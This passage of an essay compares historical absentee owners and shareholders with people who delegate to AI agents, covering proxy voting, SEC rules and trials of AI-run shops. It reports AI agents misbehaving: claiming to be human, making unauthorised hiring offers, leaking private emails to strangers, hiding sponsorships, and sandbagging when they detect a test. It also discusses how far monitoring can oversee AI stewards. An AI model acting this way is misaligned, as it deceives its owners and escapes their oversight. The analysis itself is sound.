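A family's position can therefore outlast its legal title to property. Connections seem to have mattered more than skill in the South, while skills and habits may have mattered more in China, where connections had less money behind them. But all these heirs were as capable as the people around them, and their society had a use for their abilities. Copelan needed someone to hire him as a clerk, and he was presumably as good at the job as anyone else. The Chinese grandchildren could sit the same examinations as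 their neighbours. If the Junkers' children, whose families lost their estates in 1945, had settled in West Germany, they too would have found employers who needed workers.

Ability alone was not enough to gain land. Freed people knew how to grow cotton, the region's most valuable crop, and had done most of the work, but they came out of slavery with almost no land, credit or schooling. Planters wanted to keep them working in gangs. The freed people refused to sign contracts, withheld their labour and organised politically, until most planters gave way and let families farm separate plots for a share of the crop. Their skill won them these better terms, but the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups used terror against those who pressed for more.

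Legal ownership of land seems to have made a difference for black families after emancipation. In *Black Americans' Landholdings and Economic Mobility after Emancipation*, Collins, Holtkamp and Wanamaker traced the sons of black households from 1880 to 1900. Landowners' sons were more likely than labourers' sons to own their homes, by about 7 percentage points. The few families who had bought land by 1880 may have been unusually determined or had unusually tolerant white neighbours, so the land may not explain the whole difference. Still, a planter's son who lost his inheritance could turn to an uncle who owned a bank or a father-in-law who owned a mill, while a labourer's son usually had no such relative.

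The freed people could bargain because the planters needed their work. If AI did most jobs better, many people might have neither property nor a useful skill, and they could not bargain by refusing to work. Such a person would be less likely than Copelan to be hired as a clerk and, in a society that valued money, perhaps less likely to be accepted as a son-in-law. He might still have a vote, which requires neither skill nor property. Black men in the South gained the vote in 1867 and elected hundreds of officials, but by the early 1900s their states had taken it away from nearly all of them, while they were still doing much of the work in the cotton fields.

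## Shareholders and the managers of large companies

British landowners who sold farms in the 1920s and bought securities had their assets run by company managers instead of land agents. A landlord could visit his farms, question his agent and dismiss him. As a shareholder, he might own a ten-thousandth of a railway whose managers had never heard of him. Hundreds of millions of people now own small stakes in companies, mostly through pensions and investment funds, and few could say how any one of those companies makes money.

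Veblen's *Absentee Ownership* (1923) was about owners like these. He counted anyone who didn't work with what they owned as an absentee owner, even a shareholder in a cotton mill who lived beside it. Veblen believed that engineers and workers understood production, and that the financiers acting for the owners deliberately held output down to keep prices up. In his view, the owners profited from this at everyone else's expense.

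### Who controlled American companies in 1930

Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, doubted Veblen's assumption that the people in charge of a company served its owners. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), they examined the 200 largest American companies outside banking, which held nearly half the wealth of all American companies outside banking. They defined control as the practical power to choose the board of directors, and sorted the companies by who held that power.

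| Type of control | How it worked | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | One person or small group held nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| Majority control | One group held more than half | 5% | 2% |
| Control by legal device | A group with less than half the capital arranged to have most of the votes | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | A group held enough, usually at least a fifth, to win when most others didn't vote | 23% | 14% |
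| Management control | Nobody held a large stake, so the managers in effect chose the board | 44% | 58% |

The other two companies were in receivership. The most common legal device was a pyramid. Someone who owns just over half of company A, which owns just over half of B, which owns just over half of C, controls C with about an eighth of its capital. The Van Sweringen brothers invested less than $20 million and used pyramids to control eight large railroads with assets of more than $2 billion.

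The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of 1% of the shares. Shareholders who couldn't attend the annual meeting could sign a proxy, a form that lets someone else vote on their behalf. But the managers sent out the forms and chose the people who would cast those votes, so a shareholder who signed was normally voting for whoever the managers wanted.

Their evidence for management control was weaker than the table suggests. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin pointed out in 1974 that they had firm information for only about 22% of the 200 companies and had presumed the rest. Some of those companies may therefore have had a dominant family nobody had identified.

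Berle and Means also described a fight that an owner won. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. wanted to remove Robert Stewart, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, over his part in a scandal. Stewart, who had made the company very profitable, refused to go. Rockefeller held only about 15% of the votes, so he had to campaign for other shareholders' proxies. He won with 59%. Few shareholders had his money or his name, but the case shows that shareholders could still use their right to elect directors to remove a successful manager.

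### What a shareholder can decide

Shareholders have formal authority mostly to choose who makes a company's decisions, and only rarely to make those decisions themselves. They elect the directors and vote on mergers and on changes to the company's charter, its founding document. They can also sell their shares. But American state law gives the board the job of running the business, so even a majority of shareholders can't order a company to open a mine or close a factory. Chaloner Arcedekne, by contrast, could have sent a direct order like that to his attorney in Jamaica.

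American shareholders vote on executives' pay, but the result is only advice to the board. They can also put forward their own proposals, for example on climate policy. These aren't legally binding either, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*).

Most small shareholders have little reason to use even their binding votes. Suppose a woman owns $10,000 of shares in a company worth $10 billion. If a better board would raise the company's value by 1%, she would gain $100. To vote well, she would have to spend several evenings comparing the candidates, and her one vote in a million would almost certainly not change the result. If the other shareholders do the work, she gets the $100 anyway. Economists call this free riding, and it would keep her from voting even if she were an expert on the company's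 business.

Individual investors vote about 30% of the time and institutions about 77%, according to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026). Hunter calls the small shareholder's attitude "rational apathy."

### Prices, takeovers and activists

A shareholder who never votes still has some protection, because other people have good reason to study the company. Suppose a company would be worth $100 a share under good managers but is worth only $70 under the present ones. Once informed investors realise this, they won't pay more than about $70, so somebody who buys at that price gets a fair return without knowing anything about the managers. Somebody who bought at $100 can't recover her loss by selling. The market price therefore protects an uninformed buyer better than an uninformed holder, and it works only while somebody else finds it worth the expense to be informed.

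A low share price also attracts takeovers. If the price has fallen from $100 to $70, a buyer can offer $85, replace the managers and try to restore the value to $100. If this works, the buyer and the old shareholders each gain $15 a share. In 1983 Michael Jensen and Richard Ruback reviewed studies of American takeovers and found that shareholders in the target companies typically gained about 30% from successful public offers and 20% from mergers. The shareholders didn't need to know what was wrong with the company to make these gains.

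In 1980, Grossman and Hart found a flaw in this protection. A small shareholder who expects the buyer to raise the value of a share to $100 will refuse an offer of $85 and wait. If everyone waits, the buyer gives up. Delaware's courts gave managers a further defence in 1985 by upholding the "poison pill", which lets a board make a hostile bid prohibitively expensive by offering discounted shares to every shareholder except the bidder. The bidder then usually has to persuade shareholders to replace the board before it can buy the company.

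Activist hedge funds use a cheaper method. They buy a modest stake and campaign for changes. Alon Brav, Wei Jiang and colleagues studied US campaigns from 2001 to 2006 and found that the funds got all or part of what they wanted in about two thirds of them. The target's share price rose by about 7% around the announcement.

A 2025 contest at Phillips 66, an American energy company, had a more mixed result. An activist investor put up four candidates for the board and wanted the company to split off its pipeline and storage business, sell its stake in a chemicals venture and run its refineries better. J.P. Morgan Asset Management met both sides. It thought the activist was right about the refineries but was less convinced about the break-up, according to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). It voted for two of the four candidates. Shareholders elected one of those two and one of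 the others. Everyone with a small stake in Phillips 66 may benefit if the refineries improve, though most of them probably couldn't judge how well a refinery is run.

### Owners who never let go

Dispersed ownership of the kind Berle and Means described is unusual in much of the world. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer traced the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. Only 36% of the companies were widely held, meaning that nobody controlled 20% of the votes. Families controlled 30% and states 18%, and in at least two thirds of the family companies a member of the family also helped to run the business. Many of these families held their shares through pyramids of companies, which gave them more votes than their investment alone would have.

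Founders of technology companies often keep control by issuing two kinds of share. If a founder holds 14% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote, he has 140 votes for every 86 of theirs, or 62% of the total. Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to this. The other shareholders can sell, but they can't outvote him. He is also a chief executive who understands his company, so he has never had to rely on a steward he couldn't judge, as the people who own most of Meta's capital must.

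Tesla's shareholders voted to give a manager more control. In 2025 the board proposed a pay plan that could give Elon Musk up to $1 trillion in shares if the company met every target, including a market value of $8.5 trillion. Musk wanted 25% of the votes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management seriously objected that the first target for the company's value required growth of only 7% a year over ten years, that one instalment of shares was worth over $15 billion, and that the heads of seven other trillion-dollar technology companies earned $239 million on average. The firm still voted for the plan, partly because it thought Musk was probably the only person who could meet the more ambitious targets. The plan passed with 79% support.

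The reasoning fits Hart and Moore's theory, in which control should go to whoever is indispensable. The shareholders accepted a smaller share of the company because they expected it to grow enough to make them richer. Whether they were right depends partly on whether Musk was irreplaceable, and most of them had to take the board's word that he was.

### Shareholders got the money

In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, stopped paying special dividends so that he could build an enormous new plant and sell cars more cheaply. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10%, sued him. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court made the company pay its shareholders about $19 million, but it let Ford build the plant over the Dodges' objections, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

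Shareholders in general have since fared similarly. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, who compile long records of investment returns, calculate that American shares have returned about 6.5% a year above inflation since 1900, enough to double an investment every eleven years. In 2024 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, paid about $630 billion in dividends and spent over $900 billion buying back their own shares. American shareholders were partly lucky. Russian shareholders lost everything after 1917, as did Chinese shareholders after 1949.

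A good return doesn't prove that managers took nothing, because nobody can measure what shareholders would have earned under managers who always obeyed them. It does show that most owners could go a century without understanding their companies and not be ruined.

Managers usually get their way on a company's direction. In 2025 J.P. Morgan Asset Management voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings and opposed the managers 10.5% of the time. It voted against Citigroup's executive pay because it judged that the results under the chief executive didn't justify $34.5 million, but 91.5% of the votes approved the pay. Average support for shareholders' own proposals in the United States rose to 27.9% in 2026, its highest level in recent years (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). Most of these proposals still fall far short of a majority.

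These figures may understate owners' power, because boards usually talk to their largest investors before a vote and may drop a plan that would lose. Pernod Ricard, the French drinks company, set its executives' long-term awards at 60% of the permitted maximum after J.P. Morgan Asset Management raised concerns that the awards might creep upwards. So a large institution has some authority over pay, and sometimes over who sits on the board, but much less over what the company makes or whom it employs.

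Control over large companies' political influence has gone mostly to their managers. American companies can spend money on political campaigns, and their executives decide how without asking shareholders. An American saver may therefore own part of a company that lobbies against laws she supports. British law requires shareholders to approve political donations first.

### Index funds

Some people hope index funds could one day give everyone a share of an AI economy. These funds buy shares of every company in an index and hold them, which is cheap because nobody has to choose the companies. A saver owns part of the fund, the fund owns the company shares, and the firm that manages the fund usually votes those shares. In 2019 Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that the three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies.

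A manager with 8% of a company has less reason to free ride than a small shareholder, because its votes can change the result, but it keeps almost none of the gain. If better voting adds $10 million to a fund that charges 0.05% a year, the manager earns an extra $5,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for much research. An index fund also can't sell a badly run company while it remains in the index, and selling is a shareholder's easiest remedy.

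Vanguard's staff vote the shares in its index funds under a single policy unless a saver asks for something else (Vanguard, *2025 Investment Stewardship Annual Report*). Since 2023, savers in some funds have been able to choose among several voting policies. Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 investors had done so by the summer of 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. Those 507,000 are about 2% of the nearly 22 million investors who Vanguard says are eligible, and they hold $151 billion of roughly $4 trillion.

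Investors who made a choice put 38% of their money under a policy of following the company's board and 28% under the fund's own policy. The owners of two thirds of that money therefore left the decision to managers, either the company's or the fund's. They may have had good reasons, since a person who can't judge a merger can still sensibly decide whom to trust, as Oblomov did with Schtoltz. But a policy covers thousands of votes, and the investor will probably never hear how most of them turned out.

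### Changes to the American rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, changed several voting rules in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 its staff let Exxon Mobil invite individual shareholders to give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. In September 2026 they approved similar programmes at Goldman Sachs and Tesla, and said that any company could copy Tesla's. Companies needn't offer a standing instruction to vote against the board. The investor James McRitchie, quoted by Hunter, called the design "blatantly one-sided".

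Goldman's 2025 pay vote shows how much standing instructions to vote with the board could matter. About 75 of every 100 shares were voted, 50 for the board and 25 against, so the board had two thirds of the vote. If half of the 25 unvoted shares had followed such an instruction, the board's support would have risen to 71% without anyone changing their mind.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which makes companies include qualifying shareholder proposals in the documents they send out before a meeting. State law and each company's own rules would then determine whether companies had to include them. The SEC argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds its legal powers and has held back the development of state law. Without the rule, a shareholder might have to pay to send his own documents to all the others, which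 a hedge fund can afford and a small investor usually can't. Submissions have already fallen, from 951 in 2025 to 789 in 2026, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*.

In December 2026 the SEC told firms that manage index funds that they don't have to vote the funds' shares at all. Under its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, a firm can agree with a fund not to vote, to abstain, or to vote only on certain matters, as long as it discloses this and the client consents. The firm can also use mirror voting, casting the fund's votes in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes.

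When index funds mirror other shareholders' votes, savers' shares add to the influence of whoever else votes, which makes large shareholders more powerful. Suppose index funds hold 25% of a company and its founder holds 30%. If the funds mirror the rest, or don't vote, the founder has 30 of the 75 votes that matter, or 40%. An activist with 9% would have 12%.

### Who decided this vote?

Until recently, many fund managers relied on proxy advisers, firms that research companies and recommend how to vote. The two largest are ISS and Glass Lewis. Brian Daly, an SEC official, blames this reliance on fund managers' belief that they had to vote on everything. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), he says the proxy advisers gained influence over companies without buying any shares, and admits that the SEC's past guidance helped them.

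J.P. Morgan Asset Management has replaced proxy advisers in the United States with its own staff and AI. An internal memo quoted by Banking Dive called it "the first major investment firm to fully eliminate any reliance on external proxy advisors" in its American voting. The firm's stewardship report says it uses AI to assess filings, collect data and summarise research on more than 3,000 annual meetings. Since 1 April 2026 it has used outside advisers' research on American companies only where it has a conflict of interest or the rules require an outside adviser.

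A nurse might save for retirement in a J.P. Morgan Asset Management fund that holds shares in Goldman Sachs. She chose the fund, perhaps from a short list her employer offered, but she has no say in how it votes when Goldman's board proposes a pay package for its executives. The fund's board has delegated voting to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which has written guidelines on pay. Software summarizes Goldman's filing, which may run to a hundred pages. A governance specialist and the fund's portfolio manager read the summary, perhaps talk to Goldman, and decide how to vote. The firm then submits the ballot, and Goldman's board is free to ignore the result.

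The portfolio manager has the final say. When Goldman's executives received $80 million in retention awards in 2025, before the firm had fully switched to its new system, its portfolio managers voted their funds' shares in opposite directions. Two nurses who agreed about the awards could have ended up on different sides of the vote because they had picked different funds.

Most votes get far less attention. The firm had 31 stewardship specialists at the end of 2025, so its 100,672 proposals come to more than 3,000 per specialist. Over 1,000 investment professionals share the work, but they also have portfolios to run, much like the overloaded owner in Aghion and Tirole's model. People with only a few minutes for a vote will probably rely on the summary. If it gives the size of an award but omits that the award has no performance conditions, a manager who would have voted no may vote yes without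 anyone overruling him.

Accounts of the system differ on what it does. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it will give portfolio managers recommendations, as ISS and Glass Lewis did. In its own report, the firm mentions summaries and analysis, and says it bases its votes on its own research and its talks with companies. The firm also plans to add vote execution to its voting platform, which may mean only that staff will be able to submit ballots from the same screen. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026), Daly thinks that AI offers fund managers a "compelling opportunity", but that systems able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment.

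The SEC also expects a firm that votes for clients to investigate enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. A firm could meet this duty by checking a sample of summaries against the filings. The saver can't easily check whether the firm did this, because the published record shows how her fund voted but not what the person who voted had read.

Under the new system, a mistake inside J.P. Morgan Asset Management affects only its own clients, whereas one proxy adviser's mistake could move the votes of many investors at once when they all followed the same adviser. That advantage would shrink if several large managers built their tools on the same AI model. The proxy advisers are adopting AI as well. Glass Lewis merged in September 2026 with Clarity AI, a company that sells sustainability data (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI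 centre*).

An AI agent could also work for the nurse directly. If she held Goldman shares in her own name, it could read every filing for almost nothing and vote as she would want. This would spare her the work of becoming informed, but her vote would still be too small to change a result. If millions of people used the same agent, their combined votes could decide elections, and the company that supplied it would have the kind of influence that ISS and Glass Lewis had.

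## AI systems as stewards, and people who stop understanding the work

The AI agent that votes a nurse's shares is still hypothetical, but AI agents have been managing a few small shops for human owners since 2025. These agents do the job of Oblomov's overseer, but unlike Oblomov, the owners usually monitor the work.

### Shops with an AI manager

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, let a Claude model run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* includes part of the model's instructions, which described it as the owner, although it had no legal title to anything. The model, which Anthropic named Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

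Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months. Anthropic switched to newer models, let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius still could not pay for anything, so it had to go to a human before every purchase. In practice people stepped in often, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the idea as an AI running a business "with no human input".

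People were most useful when they had information that Claudius lacked. An engineer asked it to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions in January. Claudius and a second agent that supervised it were about to agree when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour. That is below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. In a vote on a name for the supervising agent, it accepted an employee's unsupported claim to speak for a whole department. It then announced that a man called Mihir was the new chief executive, and the people running the project had to take the post back. An owner who looked only at weekly revenue would have missed all three problems.

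Andon Labs then opened its own shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company signed a three-year lease, gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, opening hours and staff, and decides what to sell and at what price. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares Luna's role to a chief executive's.

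Luna wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna issued warnings and arranged training but went no further. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. So the owner could get its way when it chose to intervene, but the problem had gone on for months by then. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

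The staff had some real authority too. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the clerk, Felix Carson, as saying in an interview, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Luna sometimes tells him to check something in the back, and he ignores the instruction if he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Carson still calls Luna a decent manager because it is flexible when people need time off.

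By September 2026, Luna's $100,000 was down to $60,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. At that rate, the remaining money would run out in less than a year, long before the lease ends.

The lab's café in Stockholm has done no better. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in about a month and took $5,700 in sales. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. The lab says old orders drop out of the text the model can process, so it places new orders without taking them into account. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and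 they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers, called the Hall of Shame. In November Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

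These trials can't show that a human would have done better, because Andon Labs didn't run a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. The lab also wants to find out what goes wrong, so it may have tolerated mistakes that an ordinary owner would have stopped. The losses are also poor evidence about how later agents will perform, because Claudius improved a great deal within months and stronger models have since overtaken the ones in the shops.

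The trials are better evidence about which mistakes an owner can see. Anyone can understand that $100,000 has become $60,000, but spotting the onion contract took unusual legal knowledge, and objecting to the eggs took knowledge of kitchens.

### Agents that bargain for people

A shop's owner can see whether it is losing money, but it is harder to tell whether an agent got a good price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents then posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

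Anthropic also ran three copies of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants didn't know this.

| Measure | Opus agents compared with Haiku agents |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
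| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| How fair people thought the deals were (1 to 7, with 4 as fair) | 4.05 against 4.06 |

The weaker agent cost its owner about a fifth of the median item's price of $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. People still found the deals equally fair.

Anthropic then asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would have come up about a third of the time. Some may not have cared about a difference of two or three dollars, or may have liked the goods from one market better. But a person with a single agent would see only one outcome and could not make this comparison.

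How people told their agents to bargain also mattered less than they might have expected. Some asked for toughness and others for friendliness, but this made no significant difference to their chances of selling or to the prices they paid. Sellers who asked for toughness got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

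The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they had little at stake. Forty-six percent of them said they would pay for such a service. In a larger trial with expensive goods, people might be more alert. They might also lose more, since Anthropic hadn't made this market especially competitive.

### From a shop to an economy

Andon Labs knows far more about AI than almost any other shopkeeper. Its staff knew that Luna might have a policy stored somewhere and that asking Luna to search could retrieve it. An heir who let a similar agent manage her investments might never find out that it had a policy, so we can learn little from these trials about owners who don't understand their steward.

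Luna's surroundings also protected the owner, because the staff were human and Andon Labs, their legal employer, guaranteed their wages. One shop can't show what would happen if the wholesaler, the auditor and the tax office all used similar systems. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) worry about long chains of agents passing work to one another. Each agent carries out any instruction that doesn't break a firm rule, so a small misunderstanding of what the owner wanted can travel a long way before anybody questions it, as the baristas in the café could.

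The trials were also short, and the agents couldn't keep any of the money they handled. Sicily's gabelloti collected rents for decades before they could buy the estates they managed, so a few months in a shop can't show whether an AI steward could turn control into something like ownership. The trials couldn't measure public influence either, because Luna had no part in anyone's taxes or elections.

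### Programmers and doctors

The baristas knew about eggs because they had worked with food. Owners who can't judge an agent's work depend on people with that kind of experience. A few experiments have tested whether people still learn a job when AI does much of it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without one, and those who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. The AI group had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill somebody checking an AI's work needs most. Programmers who had the AI write everything generally did badly, while those who asked it to explain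 things did about as well as people who worked alone. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) found no such harm in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners in Introductory Programming*. About half of the 69 beginners, aged 10 to 17, could use an AI code generator during the lessons, but every pupil had to modify code by hand after each exercise. The AI group completed more of the exercises and did no worse at the modifications. A week later, without AI, it did slightly better on a test, but the difference was not statistically significant. The compulsory work by hand may explain why this result differs from Shen and Tamkin's.

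A trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students also suggests that the design of the lesson matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some students an ordinary chatbot for practising mathematics and others a version that gave hints instead of answers. Both groups did much better in the practice sessions than students without a chatbot. In an exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one, while students who had used the version with hints avoided most of that harm.

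These people were all learning something new, but experienced workers may also lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers only examinations in which the doctor worked without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced the system, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The confidence interval for this six-point drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 points.

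The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The clinics also carried out many more colonoscopies in the later period, so tired or hurried doctors might account for some of the drop. Randomised trials generally find that doctors detect more adenomas while the AI is helping them. Patients may therefore be better off while the system works and worse off when it doesn't.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. That is good news for the company's owners, but people reverse a change only after noticing something wrong with it, so the reversal rate doesn't show how well the developers understood what they had approved. If the same people review twice as many changes, they must spend twice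 as long reviewing or half as long on each change.

The owners of that company probably never understood its code and relied on developers who did. If those developers gradually stop understanding it too, the company's accounts may not change, at least until a fault appears that the AI can't fix. Nobody has yet followed workers long enough to know whether this happens, or how quickly they would relearn.

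### Checks that work by threatening the steward

Owners of distant estates used accounts, inspections and comparisons with rivals to learn what their stewards were doing, and threatened them with dismissal, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. An AI agent has no career or savings to protect, so these threats are much weaker against it.

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues consider AI stewards under American agency law, which governs people who act for others. A human agent owes his employer loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and must pay for harm he causes by breaching these duties. Cheong and colleagues argue that liability can't deter an AI agent because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. If so, making an AI agent sign a bond, as the Lascelles family did with its agents, would be pointless.

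The company that supplies the agent does have money and a reputation, and an owner might sue it instead. But one company trained the model, another may run it, and a third may have written the software around it, so it is hard to prove which of them caused a loss. Cheong and colleagues say the usual rule that an employer answers for an employee's wrongs doesn't fit well either. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't settle which methods the agent may use, how often it must report, whether it may hand work to other agents, or who pays if somebody gets hurt. A court could fill such gaps for a human steward by asking what a competent person in the same trade would have done, but Cheong and colleagues say no such professional standard exists for AI agents.

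The AI supplier's interests may also differ from the owner's. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. A plantation's attorney could similarly buy supplies from his friends, but he could cheat only the owners he worked for, while one supplier's AI agent may shop for millions of people.

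An AI agent can also obey the wrong person without gaining anything by it. It reads its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of input, and it has no certain way to check who wrote them. William Castleman, by contrast, could hardly have mistaken a stranger for the Marquis of Anglesey. In another study that Cheong and colleagues describe, agents handed over 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than their owner called the request urgent. Claudius made a milder version of this mistake about Mihir.

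Of the threats an owner can make against a steward, dismissal has changed most in the owner's favour. Luna has no soldiers, no seat on a local council and no friends among the judges, and Andon Labs could switch it off in a moment, whereas the jitō at Yasumoto had a permanent contract. The owner may not be able to find a better steward afterwards, though, because a few companies supply most of the strong models and a replacement might make the same mistakes. A website may also refuse to deal with AI agents, so a person who owns an account may not be free to choose who runs it.

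### Checks that work by informing the owner

Accounts work well for AI stewards too, as long as they don't come only from the agent. Screens in Andon Market show the shop's sales to the dollar. Luna wrote an account, *On Running a Real Business*, 13 days after the shop opened. In it, Luna reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club, and warned that novelty would not sustain a three-year lease. That was franker than many stewards' letters, but the money left in the budget five months later was a better guide for the owner. Tomašev and colleagues point out that some results, such as a mathematical proof, are easy to check, so the owner doesn't have to trust whoever produced them. Open-ended research is much harder to check, and so are most decisions about what a business should do next year.

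Inspection becomes easier in one way, because a computer can record everything an agent reads, writes and buys. The account of how Luna came to recommend a dismissal comes from its conversation logs. Chaloner Arcedekne had no such record of what Simon Taylor told the overseer. But somebody has to read and understand the logs. Kolt doubts that monitoring can keep up with agents that rapidly make huge numbers of decisions people can't interpret. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one human expert can supervise without getting tired and missing errors, and the answer probably varies a lot with the task. Cheong and colleagues note that an agent also lacks the access to its own workings that honest disclosure requires, so it may be unable to explain itself correctly.

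The ability to copy a steward is new. An absentee planter could not have run the same estate through the same year under four different attorneys. Anthropic did something very similar with its four markets, and found that Haiku was getting worse prices, which the people it served had not noticed. Someone with no skill at bargaining can make this comparison by adding up the money. An ordinary owner couldn't arrange such a test herself, but a consumer group or a regulator could run one and publish the results.

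Tests of AI systems can mislead, just as an inspection can when the manager knows about it and tidies up beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which advanced models could tell that they were being evaluated and sometimes deliberately performed worse. Records of ordinary working days may therefore be more reliable than a special test.

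Whoever controls an agent can also correct it. After Claudius's first month, Anthropic rewrote the agent's instructions, which made it less prone to giving unwise discounts. Retraining could correct more, but most owners can't retrain their agents or even see the instructions the supplier has added.

Finally, a second AI can check the first. Anthropic tried this by giving Claudius a supervisor, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. It also missed the problem with the onions. Anthropic attributed this to both agents running on the same underlying model, and concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour. A supervisor built on a different model might have caught more problems.

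The checklist that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a customer helped much more. An owner who knows nothing about shops could insist on a rule like that and easily see whether the agent followed it. But someone who knew what usually goes wrong in a shop had to write it.

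## Could people stay in control as the owners of an AI economy?

Andon Labs can close its shops whenever it likes. But people who expect humans to stay in charge through ownership imagine a whole economy in which AI systems run almost every company and humans live on the dividends.

### Why aristocrats might be a warning

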